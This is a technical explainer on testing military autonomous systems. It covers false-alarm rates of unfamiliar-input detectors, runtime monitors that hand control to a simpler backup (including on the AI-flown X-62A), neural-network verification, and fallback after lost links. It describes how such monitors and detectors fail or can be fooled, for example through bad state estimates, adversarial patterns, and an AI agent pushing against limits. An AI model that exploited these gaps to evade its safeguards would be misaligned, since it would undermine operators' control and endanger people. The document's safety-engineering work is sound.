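Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 frames, the result would be:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,090 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or about 2%. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar frames, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is:

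*Du* / (*Du* + *F*(1 − *u*))

At ten frames a second, the operator would get a false alarm every two seconds on average, and would soon ignore them. For half of the alarms to be correct, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.095%. With the error rates that Almansour and Tonguz measured, fewer than four alarms in 1,000 would be correct.

Accuracy conceals this problem, since a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% of the frames correctly. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook illustrates this with a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. It recommends also reporting precision, the 2% figure above, and recall, the 95% figure.

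Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The detector raises about 53 false alarms for each unfamiliar frame it catches, so it is worth having only if missing such a frame is at least 53 times as harmful as a false alarm. That could be true for an armed vehicle about to fire at what may be a bus, but probably not for a scout, where each alarm takes an analyst's time. The same detector may therefore need different thresholds for different missions. The team should set them before it opens the independent dataset, because adjusting them to that dataset would make the detector look better than it is.

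The team can also run the detector only on frames in which the classifier reports a tank. These are the frames that could lead to an attack, and unfamiliar objects are likely to be more common among them. If one tank report in ten comes from an unfamiliar object, 68% of the same detector's alarms are correct. However, the detector would not catch a camouflaged tank that the classifier misses, because it would not run on those frames.

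Another remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row, but this helps less than it would if frames were independent, because successive frames share the same light and dust. With independent frames, the probability of three false alarms in a row would be 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, and the detector would still catch 86% of unfamiliar objects. If one three-frame sequence in 1,000 were unfamiliar, 87% of the alarms would be right. If each false alarm instead makes the next one 80% likely, the probability of three in a row is 3.2%, and fewer than 3% of the alarms are right. Testers should therefore measure false alarms on continuous video from many places, since the single-frame rate does not show how alarms cluster.

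Some detectors compare a whole window of frames with the training data. Almansour and Tonguz tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 images and found that larger windows generally detected a shift more often, though one method did well even with 16. At ten frames a second, 64 frames take 6.4 seconds to collect, during which a vehicle at 40 km/h travels 71 m. Their shifted windows contained only shifted images, so the tests resemble a patrol driving into a dust storm more than one passing a single strange vehicle, which might appear in only a few frames.

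### The limits of detection

No detector can recognise every kind of novelty. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) proved that in some settings no method can learn to do it reliably, however much familiar data it has. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, a truck and a missile launcher may produce the same image when each is under a tarpaulin. If only the truck is in the training data, no detector that uses only the image can accept the truck and flag the launcher. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) explains that this kind of overlap rules out perfect detection in general.

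The common detectors are also weak because all four scores depend on features that the network learned for a different task. If those features leave out the shape of the turret because it wasn't needed to tell tanks from trucks, two vehicles that differ only in their turrets will get the same scores. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods treat uncertainty, or distance in the feature space, as if it were unfamiliarity. A classifier may be uncertain about a familiar tank half hidden by smoke, yet it gives the unfamiliar howitzer a confident label. They found that larger models, more data and training with examples of unfamiliar inputs did not remove this mismatch. An enemy who knows the detector can also design a pattern that fools both it and the classifier.

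Detectors can still be useful despite these results. Fang also identified conditions under which detection is learnable, and gross faults such as pure noise are easy to catch. But the results limit what a test report can claim. Nobody can sample from everything that might be unfamiliar, so testers cannot check a general claim that a detector flags unfamiliar inputs. They can check a specific claim, such as "The detector flags 90% of frames when visibility is below 500 m."

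The vehicle can detect some shifts without analysing the image. Shaya suggests a simple rule for radar, where the system knows the angle of each image. For each class the image might belong to, the system finds the nearest angle in the training data, and it sends the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The patrol vehicle could make similar comparisons using its clock, its position and a visibility sensor. Such a rule would have caught the change of viewing angle in the Air Force test, however confident the recogniser was, but it would not detect a new kind of vehicle or a good decoy.

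## Automatic monitors that hand control to a simpler backup

An alarm for unfamiliar inputs warns the operator that the classifier may be wrong, but the vehicle can still act on the wrong answer. Runtime assurance can prevent some of the resulting harm. A monitor checks each action the AI proposes, and if the action would lead to a breach of a safety limit, a simpler and more trusted controller takes over. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes the monitor as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software. It works with any algorithm that has the right interfaces, because the only information it needs from the algorithm is the proposed action.

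### Checking that a recovery is still possible

Suppose the patrol vehicle is driving to its patrol area at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and must not cross a boundary ahead. A learned controller sets its speed and direction. The backup controller can only brake in a straight line. Ten times a second, the software does the following:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as keeping the same speed.
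2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle will be at the next check if it takes that action.
3. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still stop the vehicle before the boundary from there.
4. If it could, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. If not, the backup brakes.

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to the field, cites a 1998 paper that presented Simplex as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they are running. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula, which in words is:

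command sent = proposed command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise the backup's command

The safe set contains every state from which the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits. A vehicle that stays in this set can always recover. The monitor must check speed as well as position, because a vehicle 20 m from the boundary at 15 m/s is still within its limits but can no longer stop in time.

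The monitor needs a stopping distance to make this check. For a speed *v*, a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, it is:

distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 3 m/s², the vehicle travels 7.5 m before the brakes act and 37.5 m while braking, or 45 m in all. It covers 1.5 m between checks, so the backup takes over at the last check before the distance falls below 45 m.

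On a slick surface that halves braking deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 82.5 m to stop. If the monitor were set to switch at 45 m, the vehicle would cross the boundary at 10.6 m/s and stop 37.5 m beyond it, even though the monitor and the backup had both worked as designed.

Engineers could set the monitor for 82.5 m at all times, but on a dry road the vehicle would then brake 37.5 m earlier than necessary. They could have the vehicle estimate its grip, but this is hard to do before it brakes. They could also lower the speed limit in wet weather, since at 10.9 m/s the vehicle can stop within 45 m even on the slick surface.

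### Barrier functions

A Simplex monitor does nothing until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. Control barrier functions intervene gradually. The barrier function, *h*, measures how much safety margin is left, and is zero at the edge of the safe set. For the patrol vehicle, *h* could be the distance to the boundary minus the stopping distance. The monitor allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

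d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and *α* is a constant that engineers choose. The maximum rate at which the vehicle may use up the margin falls as the margin shrinks, and reaches zero when none remains.

Suppose *α* is 0.5 per second. At a steady 15 m/s, the margin shrinks by 15 m every second. Each 1 m/s² of braking reduces that rate by 5.5 m/s, because slowing down also shortens the stopping distance. If the learned controller is still asking for 15 m/s, the two methods respond like this on a dry road:

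| Distance to boundary | Margin | Braking under Simplex | Braking required by the barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 30 m | None | None |
| 65 m | 20 m | None | 0.9 m/s² |
| 55 m | 10 m | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 0 m | 3 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |

The usual version runs a small optimisation program at every step to find the permitted command closest to the one proposed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) criticises such filters for the computing they require and for chattering, or switching rapidly back and forth. It favours Simplex for systems with little computing power and little time to react. Simplex is probably also the better choice for a ground vehicle that can stop, but perhaps not for an aircraft, which can't stop and may need to fly along a boundary for minutes at a time.

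### Ground-collision avoidance in fighters

The best-known monitor in military service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. It takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, for instance when high g-forces have made the pilot unconscious. DefenceTalk reported 34 such accidents in US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

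The system uses GPS to find the aircraft's position and compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. It waits until the last instant because pilots often have good reason to fly low. According to the U.S. Air Force, the requirements included preventing collisions and activating only when necessary to do so. A monitor that kept interrupting low-level attacks would have failed the second requirement even if it prevented every crash.

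Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours during one series of F-16 flight tests. If all succeeded, the 3/*n* rule would give a failure rate of at most 0.19% at 95% confidence. But the crews chose the dives, so the figure might not apply to accidental ones.

The system has since saved lives in service. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but neither count can confirm that, because both leave out crashes the system failed to prevent. They also leave out needless activations.

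Auto GCAS handles a simpler problem than most monitors would face on a battlefield. Its map stays accurate because the ground doesn't move, and climbing is nearly always a safe response. The patrol vehicle could use a similar map for its boundary, but not for the people and vehicles around it.

### The AI flights of the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe flight envelope. According to The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed machine-learning agents in 2022.

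The agents flew the aircraft on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In mock dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the campaign. The fixed monitor made this pace possible. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the team could change an agent and fly it again within hours without raising new airworthiness problems.

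It is unclear how often the monitor intervened, because neither the Air Force nor DARPA appears to have published a count of automatic trips. Kohler wrote that the pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights, but that doesn't include automatic trips. An unnamed speaker in a DARPA video, quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, said there were no violations of the training rules, but the monitor may have tripped to prevent them. Without a count, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the agents flew safely by themselves or relied on the monitor.

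The flights also revealed little about combat. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that officials would not say how often the AI won. The programme's manager said the flights were meant to show that AI agents could be tested safely. The agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that those simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. Engineers added the rules before the live flights.

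*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A's flights had not included real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. Since then, the Air Force has tested AI agents with live data from an infrared sensor, and they made 27 intercepts in eight flights in April 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel programme tested safety rules to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

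AI agents now also fly modified standard F-16s, with a pilot on board who can switch them off. DARPA's announcement (2026) quoted its programme manager as saying that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat. One difficulty is that the final backup in all of these aircraft is a human in the cockpit. An uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic backup that could fly it home or land it, and handing control to a pilot after a safety trip does not test such a backup.

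*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier-function monitor that was also tested on the X-62A, at 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. The monitor supervised a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits. These included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a range of 0.2 to 4 g and a geofence, a virtual boundary on the map.

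The monitor repeatedly simulated a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculated the smallest margin the aircraft would have during it. As that margin shrank, the monitor blended more of the backup's commands into the pilot's:

command sent = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

The share *λ* was close to 0 far from the limits and reached 1 when no margin was left. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and geofence limits, but the tests exposed several weaknesses:

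- The measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The monitor limited the commanded g-force, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model assumed.
- Near the altitude limits, the aircraft moved gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.
- The monitor began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor.
- The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The monitor had no limits on pitch angle or angle of attack, which might have prevented this.

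Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the oscillation by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control there. Engineers could choose to give the backup more control if an AI agent were flying. An agent might also push against the limits in ways no pilot would try. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), put a similar monitor over a neural-network controller, but only in simulation.

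### What formal verification can prove

Testing covers only some of the situations a program might face, while formal verification proves mathematically that a statement is true for every input in a stated range. It suits simple monitors well. For the patrol vehicle, engineers could try to prove that the monitor never passes on a command that leaves less than the calculated stopping distance, at any speed up to 15 m/s. The proof would rule out coding errors that a thousand drives might miss. But it would assume a braking rate, so the guarantee might not hold if the road were too slippery for the vehicle to brake that hard. Singletary and colleagues likewise note that their guarantees depend on the model of the aircraft.

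Proofs about neural networks are harder. A common method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can produce. For example, engineers might want to prove that a tiny network with output max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each term can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so adding the ranges gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the limit. The program then considers two cases separately. If *x* is 0 or more, the second term is 0, and if *x* is negative, the first term is 0. The output is therefore at most 1 in both cases, which is below the 1.5 limit.

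Every such split can double the number of cases, so 300 of these terms can produce as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good programs avoid most of the splits, but size remains a problem.

An annual competition shows which networks researchers now attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 11 teams and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Four of the sets show the range of sizes:

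| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a controlled system stable | 275 | 6 | 80 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Classifying larger photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

The largest network entered had 138 million parameters. Researchers attempt to verify networks of this size, but the largest they can verify reliably may be much smaller. A program that runs out of time scores nothing, and the 18 problems on the largest network had a total limit of six hours, an average of 20 minutes each. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

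The limit also depends on what engineers want to prove. A proof that a controller keeps a system stable must cover its behaviour over time, and the networks in these proofs are tiny. For image classifiers, engineers usually try to prove that small changes to the pixels of one image can't change its label. If that image shows a tank, the proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same tank taken from a few metres to the left. Engineers can't prove that the classifier recognises tanks, because nobody can write a formula for all the images that show one.

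Engineers must also be able to trust the verification program. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so one error cancels 15 successes. The second-placed program, vibecheck, was built in two months with an AI coding assistant, which suggests that such tools are becoming easier to build. Another entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after only sampling inputs, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. A proof may also assume exact arithmetic, while the vehicle's computer rounds every number, so results very close to a limit can differ.

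### Testing the monitor

A proof can cover the monitor's logic, but testers still have to check the sensors, brakes and assumptions around it. They need to look for five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Test for the patrol vehicle | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Missed trigger | Drive at the boundary at different speeds and angles | Share of approaches in which the backup never takes over |
| Needless trigger | Drive safe routes close to the boundary | Interventions per hour |
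| Late switching | Slow down the computer; wet the road | Distance left when the vehicle stops |
| Repeated switching | Command the vehicle to keep pushing against the limit | Switches per minute |
| Bad state estimate | Shift the reported position; let the wheels slip | Largest error before the vehicle crosses the boundary |

A learned controller that drives well may seldom approach the boundary, so the monitor would get little testing. Testers can also use a simple script that deliberately drives at the boundary. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a hypothetical flight test, calls for testing the monitor with both a scripted controller and the neural one. Testers can repeat a scripted approach exactly, but the neural controller is still useful because it may approach the boundary in a way that nobody thought to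 script.

As with alarms for unfamiliar inputs, a monitor set to miss fewer necessary handovers will usually trigger more needless ones, so testers should report both rates at the same setting. A crew that cannot tolerate the needless handovers may look for a way to switch the monitor off.

If a busy computer takes 0.8 s to respond instead of 0.5 s, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels another 4.5 m. The monitor can add to the delay, since the Department of Defense warns that real-time monitoring may use enough computing power to affect the system's performance.

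Control can switch back and forth repeatedly if the backup brakes enough to restore the margin and the learned controller then takes over and immediately speeds up again. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin for returning control than for triggering the backup. For example, the backup might take over when the margin reaches zero but return control only when it exceeds 10 m. Testers then have to check that the vehicle does not get stuck near the boundary with the backup permanently in charge.

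Errors in the state estimate are especially dangerous because the monitor cannot detect them. If the speed sensor reads 5% low, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 41 m when the vehicle needs 45 m, so the vehicle crosses the boundary by 4 m. The monitor should have its own sensors where possible, since one wrong reading could otherwise cause errors in both it and the learned controller. Testers also have to try the backup from the states in which it might take over, including on bends and slopes, where braking hard in a straight line may be wrong.

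The Department of Defense also warns that runtime assurance makes a system more complex and requires its own verification and validation. It sees a significant challenge in defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time. The example used only distance and speed, but the real boundary would also depend on slope, grip and load.

The guidebook also suggests that machine learning may help detect anomalies. This fits poorly with its description of a deterministic wrapper, because a learned monitor could fail on unfamiliar inputs as the system it supervises does. If engineers use a learned monitor, it should be able to trigger the backup but never overrule the simpler checks.

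### Why a monitor cannot judge a target

A backup that holds a weapon's fire is easy to build, but specifying when it should take over is hard. A monitor can enforce limits based on things it can measure, such as the area and time limits that Directive 3000.09 requires. It can also block fire near a hospital marked on its map or before an operator has approved the target. TWZ reported that the X-62A's safety trips were meant to prevent "unethical actions" as well as dangerous ones, but such trips can enforce only rules that can be written down in advance.

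Whether a target is lawful depends on facts that no simple sensor measures. The monitor would have to determine whether a vehicle is military, whether the people in it have surrendered, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The classifier already has the task of identifying military vehicles, and if the army had a simple, trusted program that could do this, it would use that program instead. A second learned classifier could catch some mistakes, but it would need the same kind of testing as the first and might make the same errors. Deciding whether civilian harm would be excessive also requires a judgement about the value of the attack, which depends on the commander's plan.

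Suppose the crew of an enemy tank has climbed out to surrender. The tank is inside the permitted area, the deadline has not passed, and the operator approved the target a minute earlier. Firing at the crew would be unlawful, but it would break none of the limits that the monitor checks.

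## Fallback after losing sensors or communications

The tank crew who climbed out to surrender would depend on the operator to call off the attack, which requires a working radio link. An enemy will try to jam that link and the satellite navigation signal, and mud or a bullet can disable a camera. After such a loss, the vehicle may continue its mission with reduced capability, which engineers call a degraded mode. If it cannot continue as intended, it switches to a fallback mode, a behaviour its designers set in advance. Testers have to check that the vehicle recognises the loss in time and that its response is safe at that place and stage of the mission.

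### Recognising a loss

The usual check on a radio link is the heartbeat, a short message that the vehicle and the operator's station send each other at regular intervals. According to the *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* of MAVLink, a messaging standard for drones, components on a radio link typically send one heartbeat a second and treat the other side as disconnected after missing four or five. The patrol vehicle travels 56 m in five seconds at 40 km/h.

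A shorter limit would cause more false alarms. Suppose interference destroys one message in five at random. The vehicle would then treat the link as lost about once an hour with a limit of five missed messages, and about 23 times an hour with a limit of three.

Designers can use two timers to reduce this problem. *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, part of the manual for the open-source drone autopilot PX4, includes a timeout for recognising a lost data link. It advises keeping the timeout short for the pilot's radio control, because the drone keeps flying on old commands until the timeout expires. A second timer then makes the drone hold its position for a while, in case the link returns, before the fallback begins.

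Heartbeats can also continue after the operator's software has stopped working. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog* describes this problem in a software library for controlling drones. The library keeps sending heartbeats even if the program using it has frozen, so the drone cannot use them to detect the failure. An optional watchdog stops the heartbeats when the program hangs, but it is off by default. Testers should therefore freeze the operator's program as well as cut the radio link.

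A faulty sensor may likewise keep sending plausible values, so the software has to compare sensors with each other. For position, it can divide the gap between two estimates by the gap it would normally expect:

score = distance between the satellite and wheel-sensor positions / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

Here *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the standard deviations of the two errors. If they are 3 m and 4 m, the standard deviation of the gap is 5 m, so a gap of 25 m scores 5 and is very unlikely to be chance. The score does not show which sensor is wrong. With a third sensor, the system can identify the faulty one by comparing all three readings, unless two sensors share the same fault.

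False signals are harder to recognise than missing ones because an enemy can keep them close to what the software expects. In spoofing, the enemy transmits false satellite signals that at first match the vehicle's true position, then shift the reported position by, say, half a metre a second. After ten minutes the reported position is 300 m wrong, but if the software keeps correcting its own estimate towards the satellite position, the gap between the two may never look suspicious. One defence is to keep a separate estimate that uses only the wheels and a compass. With an error of 2% of the distance travelled, this estimate would be about 50 m out after 2.5 km, so a gap of 300 m would stand out.

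After a vehicle loses its satellite signal, its position estimate gets steadily worse. An aircraft that relies on its accelerometers has a position error of about ½*bt*² after *t* seconds, where *b* is a constant error in the measured acceleration. If *b* is 0.01 m/s², the position error is 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. The vehicle therefore has to estimate its uncertainty as well as its position, and stop before the uncertainty exceeds its distance from the boundary. Testers can check the uncertainty estimate against a surveyed track. If the vehicle reports that it is within 20 m of a point with 95% confidence, it should be that close about 95% of the time.

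Cameras can limit the drift by recognising landmarks. Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) reports that a US Navy test centre showed an uncrewed system could navigate missions and land aboard ships without GPS or pilot control. The centre's engineers check the software that tracks a ship's movement by using a scale model of a patrol craft in an indoor flight facility. A drone flying without GPS depends more heavily on its camera, so testers need to check what happens when it loses both.

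### Choosing a fallback

The responses that PX4 offers for a lost data link are to do nothing, hold position, return, land, switch off the motors or terminate the flight. A weapon may also continue to a target selected before the loss. Each choice suits some platforms and stages of a mission and is dangerous in others:

| Fallback | Where it may be suitable | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A ground vehicle on a quiet road; a helicopter during a short loss | The enemy can see it, fuel is low or other traffic is approaching |
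| Return | A scout aircraft on its way out, with working navigation | The route passes through jamming or friendly air defences |
| Land | A small drone over empty ground | It is over people, water or enemy troops |
| Continue to a preselected target | A munition seconds from impact | Its position is wrong, or civilians have arrived |
| Abort and ditch | An aircraft that cannot land on its ship | It is over a town, or its warhead is still live |

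Stopping is usually the simplest fallback for a ground vehicle, but a stopped boat can drift, and other vessels may hit it. During a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, according to a Reuters report in Dawn (2025). A boat that stopped as a planned fallback would present the same obstacle as one that stalled by accident.

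Returning home requires navigation, which the enemy may have jammed along with the link. A small drone flying home by compass alone in a crosswind of 10 m/s drifts 6 km in ten minutes. Its own side may also take it for a threat if it approaches early and from an unexpected direction. In December 2024, the US Navy lost a crewed F/A-18F fighter over the Red Sea in a friendly-fire incident involving the cruiser USS Gettysburg. A drone that can't answer its radio would probably be at greater risk. Test teams can check the return procedure by having an air-defence crew track a returning drone without telling the crew when it will lose its link.

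Some sensor or communications losses matter only at the end of a mission. In March 2012, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, returned to the frigate USS Simpson but could not lock onto the automatic landing system. NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* describes how the operators made several approaches, moved the aircraft a safe distance from the ship and ditched it. The crew later pulled it from the water at night.

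When two losses call for different responses, PX4 selects the more severe response. For example, if one loss calls for a return and the other for a landing, the drone lands. This makes the response predictable, but the more severe action is not always safer, since the enemy could capture the drone after it lands.

### The Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost control of another Fire Scout during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The Navy had programmed the helicopter to return to base if it lost contact, but it flew 23 miles northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington.

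The operators switched to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter. AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) reported that they regained control after 20 minutes, when the air defence command was about to scramble F-16s. Commanders had considered shooting the helicopter down, though the admiral in charge said they were not close to doing so. The helicopter never came within 40 miles of the capital.

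The Navy blamed a software anomaly, restricted flights and developed a correction. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on Aviation Week, reported that a command had apparently arrived just as the lost-link routine was about to begin, and the helicopter abandoned the routine. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events comes first.

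Random tests find such a fault slowly. Suppose the software is vulnerable for half a second and operators send one command a minute on average. A command then falls in the vulnerable period in about 0.8% of link losses, so cutting the link at random 100 times would have a 43% chance of missing the fault. If testers instead send one command per run, timed in steps of a tenth of a second from two seconds before the routine starts to two seconds after, about five of the 41 runs will hit the period. The Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by the time of the incident, but in ordinary flying a command rarely arrives in the vulnerable period.

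### Injecting faults

A Department of Defense guidebook recommends failure path testing for problems such as lost sensors or communications. A failure path is a sequence of events that could lead to an error or other undesired outcome. Testers cause or simulate a fault and follow what happens. The faults listed include invalid inputs, slow networks, crashes, low memory and race conditions. For each one, testers check the error message, the log, the recovery and whether the remaining functions degrade gracefully. They then add the case to the regression tests, which they repeat after every software change.

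This advice comes from general software engineering. The list includes database connection failures but not jammed satellite signals, and it sets no time limits. A test team has to adapt it to its own platform by working through each loss at each stage of the mission. For the armed patrol vehicle, with invented limits, part of the plan could look like this:

| Loss | Stage | Expected response | Time limit | Pass criterion |
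|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Driving | Continue on wheel sensors; stop when uncertainty reaches 30 m | 2 s to switch | Never crosses the boundary |
| Satellite navigation | Searching | Keep watching; mark positions as uncertain | 2 s | Every later report carries the warning |
| Satellite navigation | Attacking | Hold fire until the operator confirms the position | 0.5 s | No shot before confirmation |
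| Camera | Driving | Brake and warn the operator | 0.5 s to start braking | Stops before an obstacle 30 m ahead |
| Camera | Searching | Stop labelling objects and warn the operator | 1 s | No labels after the limit |
| Camera | Attacking | Hold fire | 0.5 s | No shot after the limit |
| Command link | Driving | Stop, wait 30 s, then go back to the last point with a link | 5 s to start braking | Stays on its outward route and stops at that point |
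| Command link | Searching | Lock the weapon; record for two minutes, then go back | 5 s to lock | No shot; sends all stored reports after reconnecting |
| Command link | Attacking | Cancel the approval to fire | 1 s | No shot without a new approval |
| Satellite navigation and command link | Driving | Stop and stay there | 5 s to start braking | Stops inside the boundary |
| Satellite navigation and command link | Searching | Stop, lock the weapon and keep recording | 5 s | No movement or shot after stopping |
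| Satellite navigation and command link | Attacking | Lock the weapon | 1 s | Stays locked after both return, until a new approval |

The one-second limit during an attack rules out sending one heartbeat a second with a limit of five missed heartbeats, because reaching that limit would take about five seconds. The vehicle would have to send and receive five heartbeats a second at that stage.

The other two pairs of losses would add six rows. The order of the losses also matters, because a vehicle that loses navigation while already driving back has to abandon that fallback partway through. To show 90% reliability at 95% confidence in each of the 12 rows, the team would need 29 failure-free runs per row, or 348 in all. At 30 runs a day, that would take about 12 days on the range, so the team would try most variations in simulation first.

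A simulator's default settings can make the results of fallback tests meaningless. PX4's *Simulate Failsafes* warns that its software simulation disables some fallback responses to make ordinary use easier. If testers simply tell the software that the camera has failed, they test its response but not its ability to detect the failure. To test both, they need to cover the lens, replay an old frame or, for a satellite receiver, feed a false signal into the antenna cable.

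The team also has to agree on the pass criteria before the test. In 2011, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) counted a Fire Scout mission as incomplete because the data link dropped out for five minutes in five hours. The admiral responsible for the programme rejected that standard, Breaking Defense (2011) reported. The link had worked for 98% of the mission, which could be enough for watching a coastline, but losing it for five minutes would matter a great deal during a landing or an attack. DOT&E's report for that fiscal year listed data-link reliability among the deficiencies the Navy should correct before fielding the system widely.

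### When the link comes and goes

Jamming, hills and buildings often interrupt a link for a few seconds at a time, and rules written for a complete loss can work badly then. Suppose the vehicle's 30-second wait restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. If one heartbeat gets through every 20 seconds, the wait never ends and the vehicle stays where it is until its battery runs out. If a single heartbeat is enough to resume the mission, the vehicle repeatedly drives for five seconds and stops for 15, and the operator can hardly control it. A better rule would resume the mission only after ten seconds of unbroken heartbeats and would not let isolated heartbeats restart the wait.

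Old commands are another danger. The radio may store an approval to fire during the loss and deliver it when the link returns, after the target has driven away and a bus has taken its place. Each approval therefore needs a time stamp and an expiry time. The test team could add these cases to the matrix:

- Restore the link just before and just after each time limit, for example 4.9 and 5.1 seconds after cutting it.
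- Switch the link on and off every ten seconds for ten minutes, and count how often the vehicle changes mode.
- Delay an approval to fire by 60 seconds and check that the vehicle rejects it.
- Have a second control station take over, as the Fire Scout's operators did, and check that the vehicle no longer obeys the first.

### Stray drones over the Baltic

Ukraine's long-range attacks on Russia in 2026 show how hard such failures are to diagnose in war. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports a count by Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem. The 39 entries occurred on 12 days, and six drones fell on Estonian territory. One hit a power plant chimney, and a Romanian air defence aircraft destroyed another. Herem said thousands of drones had attacked targets in Russia near Estonia during the period, so fewer than 2% strayed into Estonia.

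On 11 November, NATO scrambled jets after at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). A drone that entered Estonia that day had first crossed Lithuania and Latvia. Herem had no confirmed explanation for it, but listed errors in setting the routes and Russian electronic or physical interference as possible causes.

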